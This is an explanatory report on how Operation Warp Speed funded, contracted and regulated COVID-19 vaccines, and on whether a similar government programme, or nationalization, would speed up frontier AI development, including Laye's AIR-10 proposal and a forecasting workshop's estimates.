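# Operation Warp Speed as a Model for Speeding Up Frontier AI Without Nationalizing It

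## The vaccine programme and the question it raises for frontier AI

Operation Warp Speed was the US government's programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and tests, with most of the money going to vaccines. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense announced it on 15 May 2020 and ran it together until early 2021. They aimed to deliver 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), led the science, and the army general Gustave Perna led operations.

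A new vaccine usually takes ten years or more. D’Souza, Hoyt and colleagues recall in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* that many informed observers thought the programme's goal impossible. Officials first picked fourteen candidates from more than a hundred, according to HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, and eventually backed six. Pfizer (with its partner BioNTech) and Moderna used messenger RNA, a technique that no licensed vaccine had used before. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus as a carrier. Novavax and a joint team from Sanofi and GSK used purified protein, the proven method. Backing two firms per technique was a hedge. If messenger RNA had not worked against this virus, the Pfizer and Moderna candidates would both have failed, but the other four would still have been running.

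The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later, both under emergency use authorization, which lets people use an unlicensed product during an emergency. The first Americans got their shots on 14 December, and four of the six candidates eventually received clearance in the United States. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that 63.7 million doses had been released by the end of January 2021. Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to supply 200 million by the end of March. The programme beat its date for a first dose but was well behind on volume. In AI, there can be a similar gap between the day a laboratory has a capable model and the day many people can use it.

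Most accounts put the cost of Operation Warp Speed at $18 billion, but D'Souza and colleagues note that some of the officials involved put it at $26–30 billion. The contract values in the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) add up to about $18.2 billion for the six vaccine makers as of 1 March 2021, before other costs such as syringes. The usual figure is good enough for comparing the programme with what AI companies spend.

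### Paying for attempts and paying for success

Governments can support innovation with push or pull funding. Push funding pays towards the cost of an attempt, whether or not it works. In April 2020, a month before Warp Speed was announced, HHS offered Moderna up to $483 million to develop its vaccine. Pull funding pays only for success. In July 2020, HHS promised Pfizer up to $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, which Pfizer would deliver if the FDA cleared them.

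D'Souza and colleagues compare push funding with a reward for success, using the example of two firms that could each try to make a vaccine at a cost of $1 billion. One has a 50% chance of success and the other a 10% chance. Push funding gets both to try for $2 billion. If every successful firm is instead offered the same reward, that reward must be $10 billion to get the weaker firm to try, since it expects to succeed only one time in ten. The stronger firm can claim the same amount, so the expected payout is $5 billion to the stronger firm and $1 billion to the weaker one, or $6 billion in total.

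By that arithmetic, push funding is a bargain if the government knows which firms are serious. If it doesn't, it can end up paying for pet projects and padded expenses. Pull funding avoids much of this because firms are paid only if they succeed. Warp Speed used both, though sources disagree about which firms got push funding. D'Souza and colleagues say every firm except Pfizer took some. The Congressional Research Service counts only Moderna, Janssen and the Sanofi–GSK team among the six as getting money for development, and treats the rest as sellers of doses. Some of this disagreement is probably about labels. HHS described its $1.6 billion for Novavax as funding for large-scale manufacturing that would leave the government owning 100 million doses. That is formally a purchase, but in practice it looks a lot like push funding.

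An advance purchase agreement is a contract with a named firm for a set quantity of a product that does not yet exist or is not yet approved. Pfizer's deal, at $19.50 a dose, was one. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy from any firm that qualifies, for instance at $20 a dose for any vaccine that meets a written specification, which drug buyers call a target product profile. Warp Speed signed its contracts with named firms, so it had to choose them before it knew whose vaccines would work.

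At-risk manufacturing means building factories and making a product before anyone knows whether it works. A drug company would normally wait for approval, because it would lose the money spent on a factory if the vaccine failed. Under Warp Speed, the government bore that loss instead, as it did with the Novavax doses. HHS said this raised the financial risk without changing the risk to patients. The trade was reasonable in 2020. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that the pandemic was costing the United States $26 billion a day, so the entire programme would pay for itself by ending the pandemic one day early.

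The last basic idea, and the one that causes the most trouble, is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme. Some of the time saved on Covid vaccines would have been saved anyway, so it is misleading to say, as Warp Speed's admirers and D'Souza and colleagues do, that the programme cut ten years to ten months. Ten years is how long a vaccine ordinarily takes. Moderna's first human trial began on 16 March 2020, two months before the programme launched, and Pfizer turned down the development money. The time that the programme itself saved is shorter and much harder to estimate. The health figures have a similar problem. One estimate credits the vaccines that Warp Speed funded with averting 235,000 American deaths in their first ten months, but it compares having those vaccines with having none. The fair comparison for the programme is with having them somewhat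 later.

### From grants to ownership

Governments have many ways to speed up an industry without owning it. Grants give the government the least control. Congress put $3.8 billion into Alzheimer's research in 2023, and the scientists who spend it mostly decide what to do in their own laboratories. With a purchase contract, the government becomes a customer and can make the demands a large customer makes. A priority order leaves the firm less choice. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of others, and by December 2020 officials had used it on 18 supply contracts for the vaccine makers.

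The next steps involve state ownership. The state can buy shares in a company, as Washington has often done lately. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of the practice, and the biggest holding is roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel. According to Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed offering the government 5% of his company. Further along, the state can own the plant and hire a company to run it, as it did in the Second World War when DuPont operated the government's plutonium works at Hanford. At the far end, the state owns the whole enterprise and employs the staff, as with the US Postal Service. Nationalization means moving a private firm, or its key assets, into this last arrangement.

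Warp Speed falls in the lighter half of the range of government intervention. It consisted mostly of purchase contracts, along with development funding and priority orders. The government owned the doses and took no shares in the vaccine makers, which kept their management and technology.

Federal officials still oversaw the trial protocols, which drug companies normally write themselves. HHS also said that the factory capacity it paid for would go, where possible, to whichever vaccine succeeded, "regardless of which firms have developed the capacity". So a government can have a lot of say without owning anything, while a 10% shareholder may have very little.

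The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* applies the distinction between ownership and control to AI. It treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum and argues that "soft nationalization", in which the state gains more control through contracts, rules and pressure without taking ownership, is already under way in the United States. That is one writer's reading, and the essay also describes a June 2026 executive order that keeps early government access to new models voluntary and rejects licensing. The distinction is still useful, because a debate about who owns the AI companies can overlook who decides what they do.

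Robert Kadlec, one of the architects of Warp Speed, told D'Souza and colleagues that its designers modelled it on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Like the Manhattan Project, Warp Speed paired a scientist with a general, tried several methods at once, and built production plants before the tests were finished, but it left out state ownership. People often contrast the two programmes as the private model and the state model. Crediting Warp Speed's speed to private firms, however, requires working out how much of it came from the methods it borrowed.

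### Who builds frontier AI, and what "faster" means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few firms that build them. In late 2026 the main American firms are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Unlike a vaccine, a frontier model has many uses, such as writing software, drafting contracts and looking for security holes in computer networks. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release in 2026 because it was so good at finding such holes.

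All of these developers are privately owned, meaning that investors own them rather than the state, but some have publicly traded shares. SpaceX listed in June 2026, and Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Buying Anthropic's shares gives the public little control over the company. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote and that a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

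The sums in frontier AI are far larger than those in the vaccine business. Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion, more than four times the usual figure for Warp Speed's budget. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is about fifty times that budget. D'Souza and colleagues suggest that Moderna might not have been able to raise enough capital quickly on its own, but it is difficult to say that about Anthropic. Buying the company outright would also be a problem, since its first-day price valued it at around $2 trillion.

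Suppose the US government wanted more capable AI sooner. As it did with vaccines, it could pay part of the cost, promise to buy the product, carry some of the risk and remove regulatory delays, while leaving the firms in charge. It could also take over the firms, build a central project of its own, or leave the firms alone. Which of these would produce more capable AI soonest?

Whether state ownership would speed up frontier AI is a separate question from whether faster is better, and many people in the field think faster is not better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September 2026 urging the industry to slow down. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes him saying that even "an extra year or two" spent on making AI safe could greatly reduce the danger. People who agree with Amodei need the answer about speed as much as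 people in a hurry do, because if state ownership turned out to be slower, they would see that as a reason to support it rather than oppose it.

A programme that leaves companies in control leaves them free to decline, so their own wishes matter too. Pfizer declined the development money in 2020, but it badly wanted to make the vaccine, and the government did not need to persuade it to hurry. A government that wants faster AI may find that one of the leading developers prefers to go slower. At Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as adding that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure".

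There are roughly four answers to this question. One is that a Warp Speed for frontier AI would work better than state ownership, because it would add public money and clear obstacles without disrupting the companies that already know how to do the work. Another is that a state-owned or central project would be faster, since it could pool computing power and staff now split among rival firms. Sceptics of both reply that government money would do little to speed up companies that can already raise tens of billions in a day. Others would use the programme's tools for safety, security and science instead of for speeding up capabilities.

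They part on five points:

- How much time Warp Speed itself saved, once you subtract what the science and the emergency would have delivered anyway.
- What a promise to buy can do where buyers already exist, given that D'Souza and colleagues think a product with a ready market leaves such a programme nothing to solve.
- Whether anyone can define success in advance, when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, has no agreed test.
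- What faster government approval and better coordination could speed up in AI, which has no FDA standing between a finished model and its customers.
- Whether firms move faster under their own control or the state's.

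## How the programme worked: contracts, factories and regulators

Slaoui and Perna ran Operation Warp Speed with more freedom than federal officials usually get. According to D'Souza and colleagues, they could make most decisions without permission and coordinate work across several agencies. The Institute for Progress, a think tank where two of those four authors work, adds in *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023) that the programme's team reported to Jared Kushner, a senior adviser to President Trump. The programme's board could act without White House clearance.

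In GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), military contracting officials say that regular access to senior leaders took months off the usual time for buying vaccines.

### Contracts with six companies

Federal agencies normally buy things under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which fixes many of a contract's terms in advance. For five of the six vaccine makers, the Department of Defense used a looser form called an other transaction agreement, in which the two sides negotiate the terms, including who gets the patents. The sixth company had an ordinary contract. By the end of 2020 the Departments of Defense and Health and Human Services had committed roughly $13 billion to vaccines, and GAO found that about $8.8 billion of it had gone through these agreements.

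Officials described a problem and asked companies how they would solve it, rather than writing a detailed specification. This flexibility made it harder for outsiders to see where the money went. Some awards passed through industry consortia, and GAO found that the agencies did not publicly report which members had received them.

The table below shows what each vaccine maker got. The sums, the first set of dose figures and the efficacy figures come from the Congressional Research Service in March 2021, and the second set of dose figures comes from GAO in October 2021. Efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine reduced illness in its trial, and these were early results.

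| Maker | Technology | Development money | Purchase commitment | Doses ordered (March 2021, then October 2021) | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | Messenger RNA | None | $5.97 billion | 300 million, 600 million | 95% efficacy; FDA clearance December 2020 |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | $954 million | $4.94 billion | 300 million, 500 million | 94.5% efficacy; FDA clearance December 2020 |
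| Johnson & Johnson (Janssen) | Carrier virus | $456 million | $1 billion | 100 million, 100 million | 72% efficacy; FDA clearance February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Carrier virus | None | $1.2 billion | 300 million, 300 million | 70% efficacy; no FDA clearance |
| Novavax | Purified protein | None | $1.6 billion | 100 million, 100 million | 95.6% efficacy; FDA clearance July 2022 |
| Sanofi–GSK | Purified protein | $30.8 million | $2.04 billion | 100 million, 100 million | No final trial results by January 2022; no FDA clearance |

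Development money comes to about $1.4 billion here, or 8% of the total, which makes Warp Speed look like a purchasing programme. But most of the purchase contracts were unusual. The Institute for Progress reports that the government promised every company except Pfizer that it would buy the doses even if the FDA never authorized them. D'Souza and colleagues instead describe the contracts as promises to pay for each dose once the FDA had authorized the vaccine.

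GAO's account fits the Institute's version better. GAO says the government took on financial risk so that large-scale manufacturing could start during the trials, and it notes separately that Pfizer would be paid only on authorization and delivery. A contract that pays a company whether or not its vaccine succeeds is in effect push funding.

The commitments worked out to $4 a dose for AstraZeneca and about $20 for Pfizer and for Sanofi–GSK. *Operation Warp Speed and the COVID-19 Vaccine*, a Stanford teaching case (Thiagaraj and Schulman, 2021), reports that Moderna charged the United States $15 a dose and the European Union about $18, because Washington had helped pay for development. Pfizer charged more in the United States ($19.50) than in Europe ($14.70), which had supported that vaccine. Governments therefore recovered some of their push funding through lower prices.

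Between the two counts, all the extra orders went to Pfizer and Moderna, whose vaccines the FDA had cleared first. By the end of September 2021, the departments had committed at least $29.8 billion, well above the figure usually given for the programme. By October, the government had 1.7 billion doses on order, including 1.2 billion of the three vaccines the FDA had cleared.

### Why Pfizer turned down the development money

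Pfizer sold the government more doses than any other company but took none of its development money. Pfizer said it wanted to avoid the American government's bureaucracy, according to press reports cited by Thiagaraj and Schulman. Public money still helped pay for the vaccine, because Pfizer's partner BioNTech received $445 million from the German government.

Pfizer probably kept more control over its technology by refusing development funding. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the HHS agency that provided most of that funding, kept several rights in its Warp Speed contracts. It could require a company to license its vaccine abroad, stop exports, and use the technology without paying royalties. Thiagaraj and Schulman draw this from Moderna's annual report, so it is a better guide to Moderna's terms than to Pfizer's. They also saw no sign that the government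 planned to use these rights, since doing so might have discouraged companies from working with it again. The terms Pfizer avoided may therefore have had little effect in practice.

In exchange, Pfizer carried the risk of failure. It paid for its own research and large trials, and if the FDA had rejected the vaccine, the government would have owed it nothing. But if the vaccine passed, the government had to buy it. HHS officials told GAO that this held even if another vaccine was cheaper or more effective.

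Pfizer was partly inside the programme. Its contract, like the other five, carried a priority rating under the Defense Production Act, and it had its own team of federal officials to deal with. But it did not have to account to the government for its research spending.

A smaller company could not easily have made the same choice. Moderna had no product on the market at the end of 2019, and the Institute for Progress says the government gave it extra funding because Moderna could not take the risks that its larger competitors could. Anyone planning a similar programme for frontier AI would need to know how many developers are in Pfizer's position and how many in Moderna's.

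### Choosing six vaccines

According to GAO, a vaccine candidate needed good early data from animals or people. It had to be able to start its final trials between July and November 2020 and have results by the middle of 2021, and the company had to show that it could make more than 100 million doses by then. Officials also wanted a mix of technologies in case some failed. They planned for four but ended up with three, because they announced no candidate that used a weakened virus able to copy itself.

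Researchers can estimate how much a mix of vaccines is worth. In 2022 the economist Susan Athey and colleagues published estimates for 20 of the most promising vaccines in development when Warp Speed was choosing, and D'Souza and colleagues use them for a thought experiment. In the model, a vaccine can fail because no vaccine works against the virus, because no vaccine using the same technology works, or because of a problem with that vaccine alone.

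Suppose the government can back only four vaccines and wants the best chance that at least one succeeds. The obvious choice is the four with the best individual odds, 28.8% each. If their failures were unrelated, the chance of all four failing would be 0.712⁴, or 25.7%, leaving a 74.3% chance of at least one success.

But three of these four vaccines use the same technology, a killed version of the whole virus, so they tend to fail together. Including this in the model lowers the chance of at least one success to 63.1%. Replacing one of the three with the best messenger RNA vaccine raises it to 65.8%, even though that vaccine's own chance of success is lower, at 21.6%, because it can still work when the killed-virus method doesn't.

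In the same estimates, the benefit of adding vaccines shrinks quickly. One killed-virus vaccine, one carrier-virus vaccine and one messenger RNA vaccine together give a 58.4% chance. A second killed-virus vaccine would add 12 percentage points if its success were independent of the first one's, but in the model it adds 7.4. The twentieth vaccine on the list adds 0.2 points, bringing the total to 87.3%.

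Even a twentieth vaccine candidate could be worth funding in a pandemic. A 0.2% chance of saving $1 trillion is worth $2 billion, which is more than Warp Speed committed to some of its vaccines. Athey and other economists made a similar argument in a 2020 newspaper article and called for spending $70 billion on 15 to 20 candidates, but officials stopped at six.

Officials also chose differently from the model, which is based only on the chance of success, because they wanted speed as well. None of the six vaccines used killed virus, although that method had the best odds on the list. GAO explains that the three chosen technologies did not require researchers to grow the coronavirus, which made development faster and avoided the danger of handling it.

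Messenger RNA vaccines looked like the riskiest choice and gave the best results. Some experts had put the chance of one working at close to zero, but both worked. One pandemic isn't enough to judge whether 21.6% was a good estimate, but the programme would have missed out on both vaccines if it had backed only familiar methods.

Having more than one successful vaccine also helped. D'Souza and colleagues note that rare side effects, mostly in younger people, later limited the use of some of the other vaccines the FDA had cleared. One vaccine's success also did not guarantee that others using the same technology would work. Merck, with $38 million from BARDA outside Warp Speed, also tried a carrier virus but gave up in January 2021 because its vaccine did not work well enough.

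Backing one vaccine at a time would have been cheaper, since the government could have stopped paying after the first success. But if each took a year, the fourth would not have arrived until the fourth year.

D'Souza and colleagues give another reason for the government to choose the mix of approaches, drawing on a model by the economists Hopenhayn and Squintani. Competing researchers tend to crowd into the approach that looks most promising, leaving too few people working on harder ones. A funder that can see the whole field can correct this by reconsidering the neglected approaches.

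Push funding only works if the public can trust the people choosing the companies. Thiagaraj and Schulman report complaints, some made in Senate hearings, that the programme did not explain how it picked companies or set the size of its awards. Slaoui and a colleague published the three selection tests in a medical journal in late August 2020, after much of the money had gone out. Slaoui had sat on Moderna's board before he took the job, and he held shares in Moderna and GSK, which both received Warp Speed money. Push funding depends on experts who can tell a serious attempt from a weak one, and many of those experts have worked for the companies that want the money.

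### Building before the results

By January 2021 the FDA had cleared two vaccines, but five of the six companies had already started manufacturing on a commercial scale. Officials also arranged supplies in advance. The Congressional Research Service lists about $950 million of contracts for syringes, needles and vials, including $204 million for the glassmaker Corning to make 164 million more vials a year. The programme designed packaging and prepared vaccination sites while the trials were still running.

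The case for building factories early rests on the cost of delay. D’Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that having the programme's factory capacity three months sooner was worth $390 billion to the United States. The estimate puts a value on three months but does not show that building early saved that much time.

Money could not solve every supply problem. Factories were waiting four to twelve weeks for items that had taken one week before the pandemic, so officials used the Defense Production Act to put the vaccine makers' orders ahead of other customers', including one company's orders for lipids, bags and filters.

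However, the act moves lipids and filters from one customer to another and does not create more of them. Another company told GAO that its suppliers found the orders disruptive because they left less room to plan production. The Department of Defense called the act "not a miracle solution" in its record of lessons from the programme. The country was already short of factories that put vaccines into vials before the pandemic, and when Covid vaccines took up those production lines, there was less room for other life-saving medicines.

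The government also helped manufacturers more directly. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw a project that added two production suites to one factory, and seven agreements to expand the supply of materials such as glass vials and the liquid that cells grow in. The State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians who could install equipment, and customs officers hurried shipments through. When two factories could not hire enough quality control staff, the programme asked for 16 defence staff to fill in.

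Each vaccine had its own team of scientists, manufacturing specialists and officials that met with the company every day in autumn 2020. Government supply managers also worked inside the factories, so the team heard about shortages quickly. The Institute for Progress says every agency except the FDA had to tell the team's leader before approaching a manufacturer. The rule was meant to spare companies separate demands from different agencies, but two companies told GAO that at first they had to report the same information several times and could not always tell who in the government made the decisions.

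The planning was also rougher than the programme's military image suggests. In mid-2021, GAO found that about 41% of the unfinished tasks in the master schedule had no link to the tasks that depended on them. In the schedule, one vaccine's final trial could have started 667 days late without changing the completion date. Officials replied that they had never meant the schedule to be complete and had used it mainly to share assumptions about timing. They seem to have relied much more on daily contact with the factories than on a detailed plan.

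### Waste, and the factory in Baltimore

The programme accepted some waste so that it could start early with several vaccine candidates. The government committed $3.2 billion to AstraZeneca and Sanofi–GSK, and the FDA never cleared either vaccine. Such losses were small compared with the cost of the pandemic.

What happened at Emergent BioSolutions is harder to excuse. BARDA had contracted with the company in 2012 to keep a factory in Baltimore ready for pandemics. The contract required Emergent to demonstrate the factory's readiness by making 50 million doses of flu vaccine by June 2020, but according to Thiagaraj and Schulman it failed. That same month, the government awarded it $628 million to make Covid vaccines. Warp Speed then assigned the factory to make both Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's vaccines.

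In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson announced that workers had mixed up the ingredients of the two vaccines and ruined 15 million doses. FDA inspectors spent nine days at the factory and found peeling paint, residue on equipment and badly trained staff. KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*, a digest of press coverage, reports that the agency shut the factory in April and that congressional investigators concluded Emergent had tried to hide the problems from inspectors.

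The losses turned out to be far larger than 15 million doses. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022), then under Democratic leadership, gave the latest official total of over 525 million. That is more than the 400 million doses the government had ordered of the two vaccines combined, and more than three-quarters of the 673 million doses of all three cleared vaccines it had acquired by September 2021.

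A May 2022 staff report for the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis and the House oversight committee had accounted for nearly 400 million of the COVID vaccine doses lost at Emergent BioSolutions. The Hill's *Almost 400M COVID vaccine doses destroyed at Emergent BioSolutions facility* breaks this down into about 240 million lost to poor quality control in late 2020 and early 2021, another 90 million newly made doses that also failed on quality, and about 60 million that would expire in quarantine. The remaining 135 million came from batches the factory made between August 2021 and February 2022, after it had supposedly fixed its problems.

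Fierce Pharma's *Emergent destroyed up to 400M COVID-19 vaccines, far more than previously known* says the company threw away vaccine material equivalent to up to 400 million doses. The public figure before the report had been 85 million. The government ended Emergent's $628 million contract in 2021, after paying the company $330 million, as AP reported in *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker*.

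Under at-risk manufacturing, the government expects to lose money when a vaccine fails. The loss in Baltimore came instead from choosing a poor contractor and supervising it badly, because the factory failed even though the Johnson & Johnson vaccine worked. Haste probably contributed, since there were few spare factories in June 2020 and the government took one that had just missed its test.

### What the FDA changed

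A new vaccine normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 usually tests safety in fewer than 100 people, phase 2 looks for signs that the vaccine works in up to several hundred, and phase 3 tests it in up to thousands. The largest trials in 2020 enrolled tens of thousands. Companies usually wait for the results of one phase before they pay for the next. Two of the vaccine makers told GAO that this is partly because the later phases are so expensive.

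Under Warp Speed, the trial phases overlapped. Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1. All six companies still collected early safety and antibody data from a small group of people before moving on to large trials. Overlapping the trials was a financial risk, like building factories early, because the company or the government could lose the money spent on a large trial if the early results turned out badly.

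At least half of the companies also saved time by starting human trials before they had finished certain animal tests. They relied on data from other vaccines that used the same technology, or ran the animal tests alongside the human trials. One company saw no need to repeat animal safety studies for Covid because it had more than ten earlier ones of its technology, a record that an untried technology would lack.

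The FDA's main contribution was to tell companies early on what it would accept. Its June 2020 guidance included a minimum efficacy of 50%. It also worked with the programme and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to settle common endpoints, the outcomes that every phase 3 trial would measure, so that officials could compare the results. D'Souza and colleagues say that one piece of guidance went from a letter to a published document in two weeks, a process that typically takes a year. The agency also reassigned staff to review trial data as it came in, so companies did not have to wait for its comments.

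It is less clear how much of the time saved came from the regulator. The Institute for Progress says a vaccine can normally wait up to six months for the FDA's go-ahead between phase 2 and phase 3, and that Warp Speed cut this to about three weeks. GAO's review gives the same two numbers but attributes them to officials at a single company, who were describing how long the company took to review the data and start preparing the next trial. By that account, most of the delay came from the company's caution about money.

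This affects what other programmes can learn from the episode. If the six months were mostly spent waiting for the regulator, a government can speed up an industry by removing that wait. But if companies were mostly being careful with their own money, the six months disappeared because there was an emergency and someone else was willing to pay. GAO is the more direct source because its staff interviewed the company, but one company's experience is weak evidence about the whole programme.

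The federal government also helped run the trials. NIH staff found sites and volunteers for several companies, and the Department of Defense delivered protective equipment and put up trailers where a site needed more room.

Moving this fast had drawbacks. One company told GAO that it had no time to find the smallest effective dose, so it chose one that was likely to work and accepted that it might be larger than necessary. Dose size mattered when vaccines were scarce. D'Souza and colleagues cite simulations in which giving smaller doses to more people would have saved lives, even if each dose had protected people considerably less well.

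The first two authorizations were also based on about two months of follow-up after the second dose, whereas a full licence typically requires at least six. The FDA accepted this partly because most vaccine side effects appear within six weeks, and the trials continued afterwards. Overall, GAO concluded that the companies had generally followed traditional practice with some adaptations.

### Who decided what

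The government's control over the vaccines was substantial but patchy. It decided:

- which vaccines got money, and how many doses to order;
- whose orders the suppliers filled first;
- who received the doses, which it owned and gave to the public free of charge;
- what the trials had to measure, and whether a vaccine was good enough to use;
- which vaccines went into the factory space it had reserved, such as Emergent's.

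The companies decided:

- whether to join, and whether to take development money;
- how to design the vaccine, and in most cases who could use their patents;
- how much of their own manufacturing capacity to build, although the government often paid for it;
- whom to hire and who ran the business;
- what to charge other countries, subject to a right to halt exports that the government showed no sign of using.

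Slaoui and Perna, who ran Warp Speed, did not control the FDA. FDA staff could talk to manufacturers without going through the programme's teams, and the agency made its own decisions about authorization. Slaoui and Perna could speed up the work surrounding those decisions.

The Institute for Progress thinks other programmes could copy four of these arrangements: a clear commercial goal, purchase promises and other incentives that reduce a company's risk, coordination across the whole government, and quicker regulation. It attributes the military logistics and early factory building to the pandemic and says another programme may not need them. D'Souza and colleagues are more willing to copy the early building, along with the large budget, the mix of technologies and the combination of push and pull funding. For frontier AI, the closest equivalent to an at-risk vaccine factory is a data centre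 built before anyone knows how good its models will be, and the leading companies already commit enormous sums to those.

The staff's effort may be the hardest part to copy. For the first year, 10 to 12 contracting staff supported the programme directly and worked longer hours to keep up. Their office was not allowed to hire about 75 more people until around May 2021. By then Slaoui had left, and D'Souza and colleagues say the operation had quickly slipped back into ordinary bureaucracy. It dissolved at the end of 2021. An AI programme would probably have to run much longer, because each model is a step towards the next.

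## The case for a Warp Speed programme for frontier AI

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, wants the US government to support frontier AI roughly as it supported vaccines. He proposed this in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, published in the Washington Examiner in July 2025. Companies would keep building the models, and the government would do the surrounding work that he thought nobody was doing.

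Laye argues that most of the top AI researchers have moved to a few private laboratories, and he traces nearly all the leading teams back to two of them, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A government project would start well behind, or would have to take its staff from the companies. But he also thinks the companies are bad at things governments know how to do. Silicon Valley has little experience of counterespionage, and the laboratories neither coordinate with each other nor agree on what they are trying to build. The Chinese government, meanwhile, oversees research directly. Warp Speed appeals to him because it would add the state's strengths while the researchers stay where they are.

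Laye gives the government these jobs:

- define the target and set the tests for reaching it;
- pay for a few high-risk research projects in public laboratories and start-ups;
- coordinate computing power and infrastructure;
- protect the work from hostile foreign powers;
- form partnerships with allies;
- manage what the public learns about the results.

Laye's list leaves out Warp Speed's main tool, government purchases, and includes no research money for the leading laboratories. His version would therefore be much cheaper, but it would leave officials with little to offer a company that didn't want to join.

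He would send the research money elsewhere because he thinks the commercial laboratories neglect radically different designs, such as brain-inspired models, and AI's grasp of the physical world. In an earlier Washington Examiner column, *The US must step up its artificial general intelligence game*, he estimated that computing power is only about half of what AGI requires. Public money could back the neglected approaches, and the Defense Department could share its data about the physical world. D'Souza and colleagues make a similar argument for neglected vaccine methods.

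### The one-year prediction

Laye wants the programme to aim for AIR-10, an AI system that makes AI research ten times as productive. He prefers this target to AGI, which is vaguer. The target also suits a programme meant to move fast, since the programme only has to reach AIR-10 and the AI then speeds up later research. Laye expects fully automated AI researchers to follow quickly.

He was "certain" that, with the right coordination and effort, AIR-10 would arrive within a year. His only precedent is that Warp Speed produced messenger RNA vaccines in that time. He doesn't estimate how long AIR-10 would take without a programme, or how much time each of the government's jobs would save. Moderna already had a vaccine in human trials when Warp Speed began, which weakens the precedent because no AI laboratory had announced anything comparable by July 2025.

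Washington never launched such a programme, so nobody can check the prediction. The nearest thing is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump set up in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, according to AFP's *Trump launches 'Genesis Mission' to speed AI-driven research* (2025). Unlike in Warp Speed, the companies are helping the government. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece, puts the computing power that AI developers have committed to the mission at $2.4 billion.

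If Laye was right, a programme launched in July 2025 would have reached AIR-10 by about July 2026. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people, could arrive as soon as 2027. On that forecast, the companies will pass Laye's target on their own by the end of 2027, and his programme would have saved eighteen months at most. On slower forecasts it would have saved more time, but it is harder to believe that coordination could have reached AIR-10 in a year.

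AIR-10 is also close to the kind of AI that many people most want to slow down. The Townhall piece urges companies to stop racing towards AI that builds its own successors. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the government prepare to slow automated AI research if it becomes too dangerous. It also says it is unclear how much automating the research would speed up AI capabilities. Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, which nonetheless favours reusing parts of Warp Speed.

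### The forecasting workshop behind the proposal

Laye took AIR-10, and much of his case against a state-led project, from a forecasting workshop run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe the workshop in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy spent three hours online making and discussing predictions. The experts' past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA and two big AI companies.

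The organisers defined AIR-10 more narrowly than Laye's column suggests. The tenfold gain applies to teams working on better algorithms and new model designs, not to teams that run large training jobs or design chips. In principle, one could test it by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the candidate system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which team produced which.

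Participants assumed that someone in the United States had built the first AIR-10 system by the end of 2035, then estimated the chance that a government-led project had done it. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when development started and stopped, and ended up with a model it could use as it wished.

The average answer was 34%, with forecasters averaging 28% and policy experts 40%. Participants also split the total among five kinds of project and gave reasons for and against each. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* lists these in full.

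| Kind of government-led project | Chance | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% | The government would not have to pick a winner | Rival companies may not work well together |
| One private contractor | 9% | Companies already want to build AIR-10 and would gain funding | The government would have to pick a winner |
| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban private AGI research and hire the staff | Government laboratories are far behind in talent and computing |
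| Nationalized company | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for quick action | The politics are hostile, and staff might resign in protest |
| Company compelled by law | 3% | A military rival might pull ahead | Companies are already trying to build it |

Participants in the exercise gave a government-led project about a one in three chance. They thought the most likely kind was a consortium, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney compare to the Manhattan Project, and they considered a takeover of a company unlikely. Laye therefore overstated the result in writing that the exercise "confirmed that a Manhattan Project 2.0 was not feasible".

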